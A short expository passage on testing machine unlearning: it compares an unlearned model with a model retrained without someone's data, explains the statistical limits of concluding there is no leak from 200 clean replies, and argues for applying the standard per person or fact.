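A model retrained without someone's data may still predict some of it correctly, so a sensible pass/fail test is whether the unlearned model reveals no more of that data than the retrained one.

Testing can't fully confirm that a model meets such a rule. If 200 replies contain no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for a fact that few people will ask about, but not for one that many attackers are looking for.

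The binary standard makes the most sense when developers apply it to each fact or person separately. If unlearning fully removes the data of 90 people out of 100, the developer has met its duty to those 90, but still has to retrain the model or find another remedy for the other 10.
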